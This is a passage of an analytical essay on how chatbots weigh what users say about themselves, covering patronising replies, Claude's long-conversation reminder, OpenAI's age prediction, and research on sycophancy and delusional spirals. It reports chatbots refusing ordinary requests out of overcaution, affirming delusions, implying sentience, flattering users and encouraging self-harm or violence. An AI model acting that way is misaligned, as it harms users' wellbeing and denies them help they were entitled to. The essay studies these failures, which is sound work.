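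OpenAI published both models' replies to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant began its reply with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", although the user hadn't mentioned feeling broken. This is a mild case of replacing what a person says with a guess about them, because the guess didn't contradict any feeling the user had reported. If someone wrote "I'm perfectly calm, I just need the form" and the model told them to take a breath, it would be contradicting a report that only the user can make. OpenAI does not say how many of the complaints involved this kind of contradiction.

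The reply from the newer model, GPT-5.3 Instant, also contains guesses about the user. It drops the opening line, but later includes "You might not be the problem", a list of what the user tends to want from a relationship, and a mention of the user's upcoming move to New York. None of this is in the question. The guesses may have had some basis in earlier conversations, but readers can't tell from the announcement.

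OpenAI's other example is about intent. A user asked for trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant replied that it could not help anyone hit a real target at long range, offered general physics, and asked whether this was for a game, a story or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the draw weight of the bow and the mass of the arrow. Asking about the purpose was reasonable, but GPT-5.2 Instant added that it would give a "safe version" either way, so the user's answer could have made little difference.

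There is a case for erring towards concern. In *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of users send messages indicating psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% express suicidal thoughts in a given week. He points out that the first figure is at most a tenth of the rate of these conditions in the general population. Either OpenAI's detection misses most of the people affected, or their messages seldom show signs of it, in which case a model has some reason to be gentle with people who seem fine. But "take a breath" is not much help to someone in a crisis, and it shows everyone else that the model has misread them. OpenAI doesn't say that safety training caused the tone.

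OpenAI's announcement is good evidence that the problem existed, since a company gains little by admitting that its most popular model misjudged people. But we can't infer much from it about how common the problem was, because OpenAI was promoting a replacement and chose the examples itself. OpenAI reports that the new model made up facts 26.8% less often on high-stakes questions when it could search the web, but gives no figure for tone.

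Other companies' models behave similarly. Anthropic's Claude tends to tell users to go to bed. Gadget Review's *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep* quotes an Anthropic employee who conceded that Claude often did this to him in the daytime and could be "too coddling at times".

### Claude's reminder in long conversations

Before a conversation starts, a chatbot company usually gives its model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see. Anthropic's *System prompts* reproduces the ones for several 2025 models. According to the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations, so Anthropic may add a "long conversation reminder" to the end of the user's message.

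Some users discovered the reminder in the reasoning that Claude displays before it answers. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, an opinion article in *UX Magazine*, reproduces four sentences from it. They instruct Claude never to open with praise, to evaluate claims critically instead of agreeing automatically, to give honest feedback even when it is unwelcome, and to avoid reinforcing a person's beliefs if it notices signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality. Fitzgerald argues that the reminder turned Claude from a collaborator into a suspicious critic and made users feel they were being monitored for mental illness. His evidence is thin because he gives no transcripts and quotes only one unnamed user, who complained that every sufficiently long conversation had turned into a discussion of the reminders.

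Anthropic's published prompts support part of the complaint. They don't include the text of the reminder, but all four sentences appear word for word in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), in a prompt dated 5 August. The later prompt for Sonnet 4.5 keeps only the sentence about mental health and adds a mention of reminders. Anthropic may have moved the other three sentences into the reminder, though it doesn't say so.

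The sentence about mental health applies only if Claude notices signs of a problem, so the wording does not support the strongest version of the complaint, that Anthropic told Claude to treat long conversations as a symptom. But a conditional instruction can affect more than its author intended. When Arnold and colleagues told a model in the urn game, truthfully, that reports "are not always accurate", it declined to assess speakers far more often. And if length triggers Claude's reminder, a novelist forty messages into a plot would trigger it as easily as someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them.

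Anthropic made the case for such safeguards in a post on protecting users' well-being, arguing that telling people what they want to hear is especially harmful when they may be losing touch with reality. It also found that models have trouble changing course once a conversation has gone wrong. When newer models took over real conversations in which an older Claude might have been too agreeable, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushback, and admits that this pushback "can sometimes feel excessive to the user". The post includes no test of the reminder, so it doesn't show whether the reminder works.

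Mowshowitz considers inserting text into users' conversations a terrible strategy that damages trust. If Anthropic must look for danger, he thinks it should use a separate classifier, a program that checks conversations from outside without disturbing ordinary ones. He concedes that insiders may know of harms he can't see. Fitzgerald mainly demands that safety measures be invisible. That would spare users the insult of reading the instructions, but it wouldn't change how Claude treats them. Users would notice that Claude had become colder and couldn't find out why.

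The reminder still existed in November 2026. In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a prompt dated 9 November, Anthropic describes it as a way to help Claude keep its instructions. The surrounding text is more careful than in 2025. Anthropic tells Claude to assume that "the person is a capable adult" unless it suspects that it is talking to a minor, and says that reasonable disagreements "should not be considered detachment from reality". The second instruction matters more because it addresses the problem that Bye and Kuhlmann described, in which a person's protest counts as another symptom.

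Elsewhere in the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude what to do if someone mentions distress or a difficult experience and then asks for information they could use to harm themselves, for example about medications or bridges. Claude should withhold the information and talk about the distress. Here Claude believes the report and acts on it, but a recently bereaved user with an ordinary question about painkillers could get a worse answer for having mentioned the death. Anthropic evidently accepts this effect on honest users because a mistake in the other direction could kill someone.

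Published prompts are evidence of what a company told its model to do, but they don't establish how the model behaved. They are also incomplete. Anthropic explains on its current *System prompts* page that it publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search off. Chats with web search on use unpublished versions.

### A stated age that software can override

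OpenAI's age prediction, which it began rolling out in January 2026, can override the date of birth a user has given. OpenAI now lists the general topics people talk about among the signals it uses for the prediction. The estimate can change, so an adult who has used the adult version for months may get an email explaining that the account has moved to the teenage version.

Since August 2026, that version has been ChatGPT for Teens. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI enrols every under-18 user it can detect, and that the chatbot avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. It may also reduce sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content such as gore, dangerous viral challenges and unhealthy dieting. Users can still study, write and ask questions, so an adult who only wants help with a spreadsheet might never notice the change.

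An adult who does notice the mistake can't correct it by saying so. The settings page displays an age category but doesn't let users edit their date of birth. They have to pass the selfie or ID check, which is run by an outside company, Persona. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only age information. Once they pass, OpenAI stops predicting their age. In January, OpenAI promised that misclassified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. OpenAI now says on its help page that verification isn't available to every account, although adults can verify at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version.

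TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers were put in the under-18 version, and quotes users who would rather cancel than send a selfie. TechRadar guesses that late-night use or questions about teenage topics might trigger the software. Neither TechRadar nor OpenAI gives an error rate.

Even accurate software would misclassify many adults as minors, because most users are adults. Suppose, using invented figures, that minors hold 5% of accounts and the software correctly classifies 95% of minors and 95% of adults. Of 10,000 accounts, 500 belong to minors, and the software flags 475 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 adults, which is another 475, so half of the flagged accounts belong to adults.

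Changing the assumptions can make the result worse for adults:

| Illustrative assumptions, for 10,000 accounts | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% minors, software right 95% of the time for both groups | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| The same, but half of the minors gave their true age at sign-up | about 238 | 475 | 67% |
| 5% minors, software more cautious: catches 99% of minors but wrongly flags 15% of adults | 495 | 1,425 | 74% |

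The second row is the most relevant to self-reports. Minors who admit their age get the teenage protections without any prediction, so the software's predictions can only change the treatment of people who said they were adults. Because that group excludes the minors who admitted their age, a larger share of the remaining flags are mistakes. The third row matters because OpenAI defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure, which presumably means accepting more errors about adults to miss fewer minors.

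OpenAI may still be right to act on a flag despite these figures. In the first row, a flag raises the chance that an account belongs to a minor from 5% to 50%. OpenAI also counts the user's stated age as one of its signals. If the restrictions are a small inconvenience to adults and protect minors from serious harm, it can be sensible to apply them when there is a 50% chance that the user is a minor. OpenAI argues that teenagers differ from adults in how they perceive risk, control impulses and respond to peers. The minors who most want restricted material are also the most likely to give a false birth year.

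A rule that relies only on what users say about their age would also penalise honest teenagers. Anthropic requires users of Claude to be 18 or over and has them confirm this when they sign up. If a user later mentions being younger, Anthropic's classifiers flag the conversation for review, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. A 16-year-old who mentions her age could therefore lose an account that she would have kept by staying quiet. Anthropic was developing a classifier for subtler signs of age, which would reduce this disadvantage to honest teenagers but could also mistake adults for minors.

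The case for overriding adults is weaker if the teenage version doesn't protect teenagers. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online. Some of the guardrails worked. OpenAI had promised to alert parents when a child might be in serious danger, but a tester posing as a 13-year-old, using an account linked to a parent, talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. In other tests, even an hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder didn't trigger one. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports the same findings.

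The girl plainly stated that she intended to harm herself, but this failed to set off the alert system built for that purpose. The missing alerts don't prove that the chatbot's replies ignored her, since OpenAI may run the alerts separately. But they do mean that an adult whom OpenAI wrongly places in the teenage version is restricted by protections that may not reach the children who need them.

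OpenAI could say more about its errors than it does. It knows how many accounts it has flagged as belonging to minors and how many of their owners have since proved they are adults. Dividing the second number by the first would give the minimum share of flags that were wrong, because some adults will refuse the check or never notice that their account changed.

### Who decides in real conversations with Claude

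*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. These were ordinary traffic, whereas complaints describe the worst moments of people who chose to complain. The study looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a person ends up with false beliefs, value judgements that are not their own, or actions that don't fit their values.

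To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on the potential for each kind of disempowerment. On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of people's ratings. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating the results as precise.

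Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, usually because Claude endorsed what the user already believed. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives this rate as 1 in 1,300 and the rate for users handing over their decisions as 1 in 6,000. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common when people talked about their own lives, making up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and wellness, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

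In these conversations, Claude told users whether they had behaved well, called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and wrote messages for users to send word for word. Sharma and colleagues found that users nearly always asked for the moral verdicts and seldom objected to them. Giving users a judgement they asked for differs from discounting what they say. If a user asks "what should I do?" and the model tells her to leave her boyfriend, it replaces her judgement with its own at her request. If she had written that she wanted to stay and needed help with one argument, the model would have overridden what she said by giving the same advice.

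The two problems can still overlap. In one group of conversations, about 50 users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to a partner or relative, and many regretted it. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Their intuition reflected what they wanted but had too little influence on the message. It is unclear from the logs whether they had told Claude about it beforehand.

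Sharma and colleagues don't report how often Claude protected people's judgement, and counting low ratings wouldn't show it. The lowest rating for value judgements describes a model that helps users clarify their own values, but conversations that involve no value judgement would also be rated low, because they pose no risk to the user's judgement.

To learn what users thought, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users had visibly acted against their own values or judgement, often with expressions of regret. But it was above average when users had come to believe something false and acted on it, presumably because they didn't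 know it was false.

Users chose whether to give these ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked what they thought. Still, the results are a warning to any developer who plans to train on user approval. In a further test on 360 invented prompts, the researchers used a preference model, which scores replies in training, to pick the best of up to 32 replies. Picking from more replies did not much change the share of picked replies that were disempowering, so the preference model did little to steer Claude away from such replies.

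The study also helps in judging the first two cases. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues think that safety should come before autonomy for people in such a crisis. But at that rate, a model that assumed every user was in crisis would be wrong about 299 users in 300. Conversation length is a somewhat better clue, since many of the worst cases ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges. But even if severe distortion of reality were ten times as common in long conversations as in general, more than 99% of long conversations would still be free of it.

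### Why nobody knows how often it happens

None of these sources shows how often chatbots discount what users say. The complaints don't come with a total number of conversations to compare them with, and a widely shared joke can make an occasional phrase seem constant. Complaints are also more likely to cover errors that users can see. An adult who gets an email moving her account to the teenage version knows that OpenAI has misjudged her, but the school librarian who asks for a letter and gets knee exercises may conclude only that chatbots are bad at writing letters.

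Researchers can count all the conversations in a set of chat logs, but they can seldom tell from the logs what is true about the user. A researcher can see that the librarian mentioned a broken lift and that the reply left it out. If the reply had instead expressed doubt about the broken lift, the researcher couldn't tell whether the doubt was justified without knowing whether the lift was working. The researcher also can't see anything the librarian held back. If she gives up and closes the window, her conversation may look the same as one that ended because the user was satisfied.

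Companies could measure part of this with methods they already have. A classifier could find conversations in which users state a constraint or a wish, and check whether the reply respects it. This would show how often replies ignore the user and how often they flatly contradict the user. Sharma and colleagues' ratings can't do this because they measure how far users hand their judgement over to Claude, and a user whom Claude overrules hasn't handed hers over.

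## Believing users too much: the trade-off with sycophancy

Nobody knows how often chatbots discount what users say, but researchers have documented in detail what can happen when chatbots make the opposite error, sycophancy, which means agreeing more than the evidence warrants. Developers have good reason to train sycophancy out of their models. But experiments on exam questions suggest that this training can also make a model harder to persuade of anything, which would be a serious drawback if it extended to what users say about themselves.

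### Delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. In a delusional spiral, a user's false beliefs and the chatbot's encouragement reinforce each other over a long exchange. Nine of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, for instance about travelling faster than light, and three felt that someone was watching them.

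The researchers defined 28 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest, and used a Gemini model to check every message for them. Its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time, so the percentages are approximate. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One told a user that an insight was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In 21.2%, the chatbots implied that they were sentient.

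Two of the researchers personally checked the messages about suicide and violence. After 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings 66.2% of the time and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time. In 9.9% of cases they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. After 82 messages about violence towards others, the chatbots discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged it, 17% and 33.3%.

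The researchers looked for cases that had gone badly and left out logs without signs of delusion, so the study can't show how common such spirals are. It also had no comparison group, so it can't establish that the chatbots caused the delusions. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Some of them might have become ill without using a chatbot. But people in a first episode usually have no diagnosis to mention, so a model can't rely on users to disclose the risk.

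### Approval in ordinary quarrels

Most people who ask a chatbot for personal advice are not delusional, but too much agreement can affect them too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000. On average, eleven models still told the user they were not at fault in 51% of cases. In an example reported by The Decoder, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply said visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

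Cheng and colleagues then ran two randomised experiments to find out what such approval does to people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or sided with the human verdict. In the second, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Participants gave their answers on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how the sycophantic group's average differed from the other group's:

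| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The version of the study published in *Science* in 2026 includes three experiments with 2,405 participants and reaches the same conclusion. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that in real conversations with Claude, users gave potentially disempowering exchanges more thumbs up than average.

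The smaller effects in the second experiment are the better guide to ordinary use because its participants had a stake in the conflict. However, the researchers measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. In the first experiment, some of the gap may have come from the critical reply persuading people they were wrong, rather than the approving reply persuading them they were right.

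In all these conflicts, the model had only the user's account. There was little reason to doubt that the user was hurt or that the argument had happened roughly as described, but the model wrongly treated that account as enough to decide who was right. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A better model could believe the user and still ask how the other person saw the argument.

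### Does a less sycophantic model listen less?

People usually explain sycophancy as approval-seeking that models learn from being trained on human ratings. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) instead treat factual sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's false claim, as a failure of in-context updating. This is the generally useful process by which a model revises its answer in light of information given during the conversation. On this view, the model gives the user's claim too much weight, as it might with a claim from anyone else.

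To test this, they gave two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) multiple-choice exam questions that the models could answer correctly. They then added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied its stated source. In one version, the user wrote "I believe the answer is" followed by the wrong option. In others, they attributed the claim to a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

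The models adopted wrong answers from every kind of source. They followed users somewhat more often than unnamed third parties, but followed credible sources far more often than users. They were also more likely to adopt an answer when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy. When a user and a professor supported different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the professor. If sycophancy toward the user were the only cause, they should have mostly sided with the user.

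A model influenced by a user's false claim might still have been trying to please whoever would read the reply. To test this, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they told the models that the score depended only on being correct. The false claim influenced the models about equally in both cases. Models could also have produced this result by ignoring the instructions, so the researchers checked whether the models understood the setup and could act on it. They asked the models who would receive the reply, and added a second task in which the best choice depended on whether the user would see it.

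Shapira and colleagues then asked whether models that resist users' suggestions also resist good information. For half of the questions in this comparison, the model's first answer had been wrong and the added claim was correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the same claims came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%.

Opus was harder to persuade than Sonnet but no better at telling credible sources from weak ones. Its adoption rate rose by only 6 points when the source was credible, compared with 20 for Sonnet. It looks like the better model only on the first pair of figures, because it also ignored most of what credible sources told it, including corrections it needed. Sonnet was hardly ideal either, since it accepted users' unsupported claims in more than three quarters of cases.

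Differences between models might only reflect how firmly each holds its first answer, so the researchers also tried to reduce sycophancy within each model. They used system prompts that mentioned only the user, including one telling the model to "treat the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate". For two small open models, they also tried altering the models' internal activity. The prompts made models less likely to adopt credible sources' claims as well. The drop in sycophancy was closely correlated with the drop in adopting those claims, at 0.87 for the leading models and 0.90 for the two small ones.

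### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

In the two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared cause. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely the model's sycophantic answers would become if they set that weight to zero. The estimate is

effect of removing w ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ℓ is a measure of how unlikely the model finds the sycophantic answer, and ∂ℓ/∂w is how fast ℓ changes as w changes. They averaged this over 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user. After protecting the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, they set the 1,000 highest-scoring ones to zero, out of billions.

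Llama then gave in to users on 37.5% of new questions, down from 57.4%, and its scores on general tests of knowledge, reading and programming hardly changed. But it became less responsive to sources described as reliable in the prompt. The next table shows how far each claim moved the models towards the answer it supported, measured in log-odds, where 0 means no movement.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
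|---|---|---|---|---|
| User supports a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| User supports the correct answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source supports a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source supports the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the change reduced the effect of the user's wrong suggestions by 35%, but it reduced the effect of the reliable source's corrections by 53%. The result was better in Qwen, where the wrong suggestions lost 42% of their effect and the corrections lost 25%. Corrections were weakened in both models, but the smaller loss in Qwen leaves some hope of a more selective fix.

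When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, and selecting for plain factual recall gave about 1%. So the two behaviours depend partly on the same weights.

Removing these weights did not consistently affect flattery or the validation of users' moral views. Stopping a model from adopting wrong exam answers may therefore not stop it from validating the person who left rubbish on a tree.

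### What exam questions leave out

Users have no special authority over exam facts. If a user and a professor disagree, a model should normally side with the professor about chemistry but with the user about whether the user is in pain. Shapira and colleagues didn't test whether models change which source they favor in this way, so their results don't directly measure how much weight models give to self-reports.

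There is some reason to hope the resistance would not carry over. In the urn game, the same Opus 5 treated every reporter's word as about 90% reliable. It couldn't know which chip a reporter had drawn, whereas it had its own answer to each exam question. Its resistance may come from confidence in those answers rather than distrust of speakers. If so, it should resist less when a school librarian describes their knees, because it has no prior answer about them.

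The instruction to treat users' claims as hypotheses is more worrying, because it makes no exception for what users say about themselves. A model that applied it literally would treat "my knees hurt" as something to check. On the KaBLE questions, models denied more of users' stated beliefs when told to check facts first, which gives some grounds for concern. Nobody seems to have measured how instructions against sycophancy affect whether models believe users about their pain, wishes or circumstances.

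### Accepting a report without endorsing the inference

A model can avoid much of the conflict between believing users too little and believing them too much by separating what they feel, believe or have seen from what they infer from it. It can accept that a user is convinced they have discovered faster-than-light travel without agreeing that the physics works. For example, it can acknowledge that the user has put months into the work and that it matters to them, without telling them they have overturned Einstein.

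Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) use a similar distinction to define sycophancy in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They call a reply sycophantic only if the user expresses a belief, preference or view of themselves, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less sound, for instance by leaving out a needed correction. Comforting a frightened user is therefore not sycophantic, nor is changing an answer because the user has supplied good evidence. The definition does cover building on a false assumption without examining it, which they call "premise endorsement". The third condition is the hardest to apply because it requires knowing how much the user's report should have changed the reply. Their position paper includes only a small pilot with 48 examples.

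In the chat logs, Moore and colleagues coded acknowledging the feelings behind a violent or suicidal thought separately from encouraging the act. They note that talking about such feelings can help people, while indulging the fantasy may make things worse. A developer who reduced both kinds of response would therefore remove useful responses along with dangerous ones.

### A user who says someone is following her

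Some reports are much harder to divide. Suppose a user writes: "The same grey van has been behind me three evenings this week. My old boss is having me followed. I'm too scared to go home."

Her fear is an inner state, and the model should accept it. The van is a circumstance, and she probably did see a grey van on three evenings, but it may not have been the same one. She infers that her old boss is behind it, and nothing in the message supports that. It could still be true, because former employers and partners do sometimes stalk people.

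If the model tells her that she sounds paranoid and should see a doctor, it treats her report as a symptom, and she may go home to a real stalker. If it replies that her boss is clearly tracking her, it may strengthen a delusion. The second danger is real. One person in Moore and colleagues' logs believed they were being watched and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

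In a reasonable reply, the AI would take her fear seriously and suggest going somewhere with other people around, calling a friend, and contacting the police if she feels in danger. This advice is useful whether or not anyone is following her. The AI would ask why she thinks it is the same van and whether her boss has ever threatened her. It would also tell her plainly that nothing she has described so far shows who is driving.

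But some advice helps in one case and harms in the other. Keeping a list of times and number plates would help a stalking victim persuade the police. Someone with a persecutory delusion who looks for grey vans will find plenty of them, and may take the list as proof. The model has to judge which case is more likely. A threatening text from the boss makes stalking more plausible, whereas a belief that number plates spell out secret messages suggests illness. With neither, the model should leave the question open and keep asking. Separating her fear from her explanation makes this judgement easier, but the model still has to make it.

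Models also find it hard to keep a question open. In the forum post *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026), models correctly criticised delusional claims presented on their own, but affirmed the same claims in longer conversations with simulated users. Telling a model to be honest produced a correction, but it drifted back within a few turns. Luthra suspects that models follow the pattern of their own earlier approving replies, though he didn't test this, and most of his trials used one small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. If he is right, later replies to the woman will tend to follow the reply to her first message, so that first reply matters a great deal.

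The distinction also doesn't justify treating every report as if it contained an inference. When the librarian says her knees hurt, there is no further conclusion for the model to be cautious about.

### Disagreeing kindly and clearly

A model that accepts someone's feelings but rejects their conclusion has to tell them that it disagrees. Psychologists use the term "conversational receptiveness" for showing that one has understood another person's view while remaining free to disagree. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, give the example of a user who likes a poem that the model thinks is bad. A receptive model says it can see why the user likes the poem but that the poem has important flaws, while a deferential model calls the poem excellent.

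Common tests of sycophancy penalize a receptive tone even when the judgment is unchanged. Isley and colleagues took comments from a Reddit forum that told people they were in the wrong and had a model rewrite them to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the rewrites scored as much more sycophantic on standard measures of social sycophancy, which count things like validation and indirectness. Training a model to do well on those measures could therefore make it colder without making it more honest.

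This criticism doesn't undermine Cheng and colleagues' main result, because they measured whether a reply approved of what the user had done, not how warm its tone was. It does weaken Shapira and colleagues' finding that removing weights did not reduce social sycophancy, because they used some of the same measures and so may partly have been measuring tone.

People seem to like receptive criticism. In an experiment with 200 participants, receptive versions of human comments scored 1.5 points higher for quality than the originals on a seven-point scale, and participants thought the person being criticized would be more likely to listen to them. The results were similar among participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong. Rewriting models' replies raised their scores by only 0.13 points, probably because most were already fairly receptive.

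Asking a model to be more receptive can also change its verdict. Isley and colleagues presented each conflict twice, once as the user's own story and once in the third person, and compared how much blame the model gave the user. A score of 0.5 means the model was equally lenient both times, and a higher score means it was more lenient when the story was the user's own. A prompt asking for receptiveness moved Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models wrote their normal reply first and then revised only its manner, they scored 0.48 and 0.50. A score of 0.5 shows only that a model is consistent, though, because a model that excused everybody in both versions would also score 0.5.

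Gentle disagreement can also be too vague to notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes how seven models responded when users asked for study resources or academic papers and made a false claim in passing. The models pushed back in 65.3% of replies, but often only indirectly, such as by calling the claim an oversimplification. The replies averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained any pushback.

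The researchers then had 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rate false statements before and after reading such replies. When the pushback was only indirect, English and German speakers then rated the statement as inaccurate about 29% of the time. Explicit refutation raised this to 46.7% in English and 43.8% in German. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that affirmed first and then pushed back indirectly produced a significant change, so the best phrasing may depend on the language or on who took part.

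The two experiments support different conclusions about hedging. Hedging helps a reply seem receptive, but it is also one of the ways models obscured their corrections. Isley and colleagues asked which reply people preferred and expected others to listen to, whereas *Pushback in a Haystack* measured whether readers' beliefs changed. A model can probably get most of the benefit of both receptiveness and clarity by being warm about the person's reasons and blunt about the fact. The frightened woman needs to hear that her fear makes sense and, in a sentence she can't miss, that she doesn't yet know who is in the van.

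Warmth also has to respond to something the user has actually said, which ChatGPT's "Take a breath" often didn't.

### When a distressed user asks for help

A model may suspect that what a distressed user asks for won't make them feel better. Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Capitulation*, tested three models with an invented user who has had a terrible day and feels that people treat her as past her prime at thirty. In one version, she asks which luxury item would make her look impressive, since she is the only one without a designer bag. In the others, the user asks how to meet someone famous, or how to lose weight, perhaps with appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery.

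| Model | Told the user it wouldn't solve the problem | Helped with the request anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

Lee faults models that sympathise with users about an unfair world, tell them the purchase won't help, and then give them shopping advice anyway. Users may ignore the warning and keep the advice. But Lee also criticises Claude for withholding all practical help, which assumes that the user's goal is illegitimate.

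GPT-5.4's answer about the bag seems the best of the three. It told the user that a bag isn't why people don't take her seriously, but suggested a simple, structured one in case she still wanted it, so it respected her wish without accepting her inference. Claude told her it was "more concerned about why you're feeling so beaten down" and gave no advice about bags. It treated her wish as a symptom of her distress, although a person can have a bad day and also want a bag.

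Grok went wrong in a different way when the user asked about losing weight. It told the user that people look down on "excuses, not scales", which endorses looking down on the user. Claude's caution is easier to defend here, because drugs and surgery carry physical risks and the user is considering them on a very bad day. Claude could still have helped with ordinary ways of losing weight.

These results come from only three invented conversations. Lee ran each one 100 times per model with randomness set to its minimum, so the 900 sessions are close to 100 repeats of the same nine. Lee also didn't include a calm user who asked for the same things, so we can't tell whether Claude withheld help because the user was distressed or would have refused anyone who wanted a bag to impress people.

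## Designing models that give self-reports the right weight

A model can leave open whether a frightened user is being followed, but it still has to decide what to tell her. It usually can't check what people say about themselves, so it risks either acting on a false report or failing to act on a true one. Decision theory has a simple rule for choosing between these risks.

### When to act on an uncertain report

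Let p be the probability that a report is true, B the cost of wrongly believing it and D the cost of wrongly doubting it. If the model acts on the report, it goes wrong only when the report is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × B. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is p × D. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > B / (B + D)

If acting on a false report would do as much harm as dismissing a true one, the model should act on any report that is more likely true than false. When one error would do more harm than the other, the required probability changes, sometimes by a lot.

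Suppose a user has been joking for half an hour and then writes that he has crushing chest pain. The model estimates a 30% chance that he means it. If it tells him to call an ambulance and he was joking, he may waste a crew's time, but if it ignores him and he wasn't, he could die. If wrongly doubting him is nine times as harmful as wrongly believing him, which is probably an underestimate, the model should tell him to call whenever the chance that he means it is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. At 30%, it should tell him to call. Among 100 such users, believing everyone would do 70 units of harm (70 mistakes at 1 each), while doubting everyone would do 270 (30 mistakes at 9 each).

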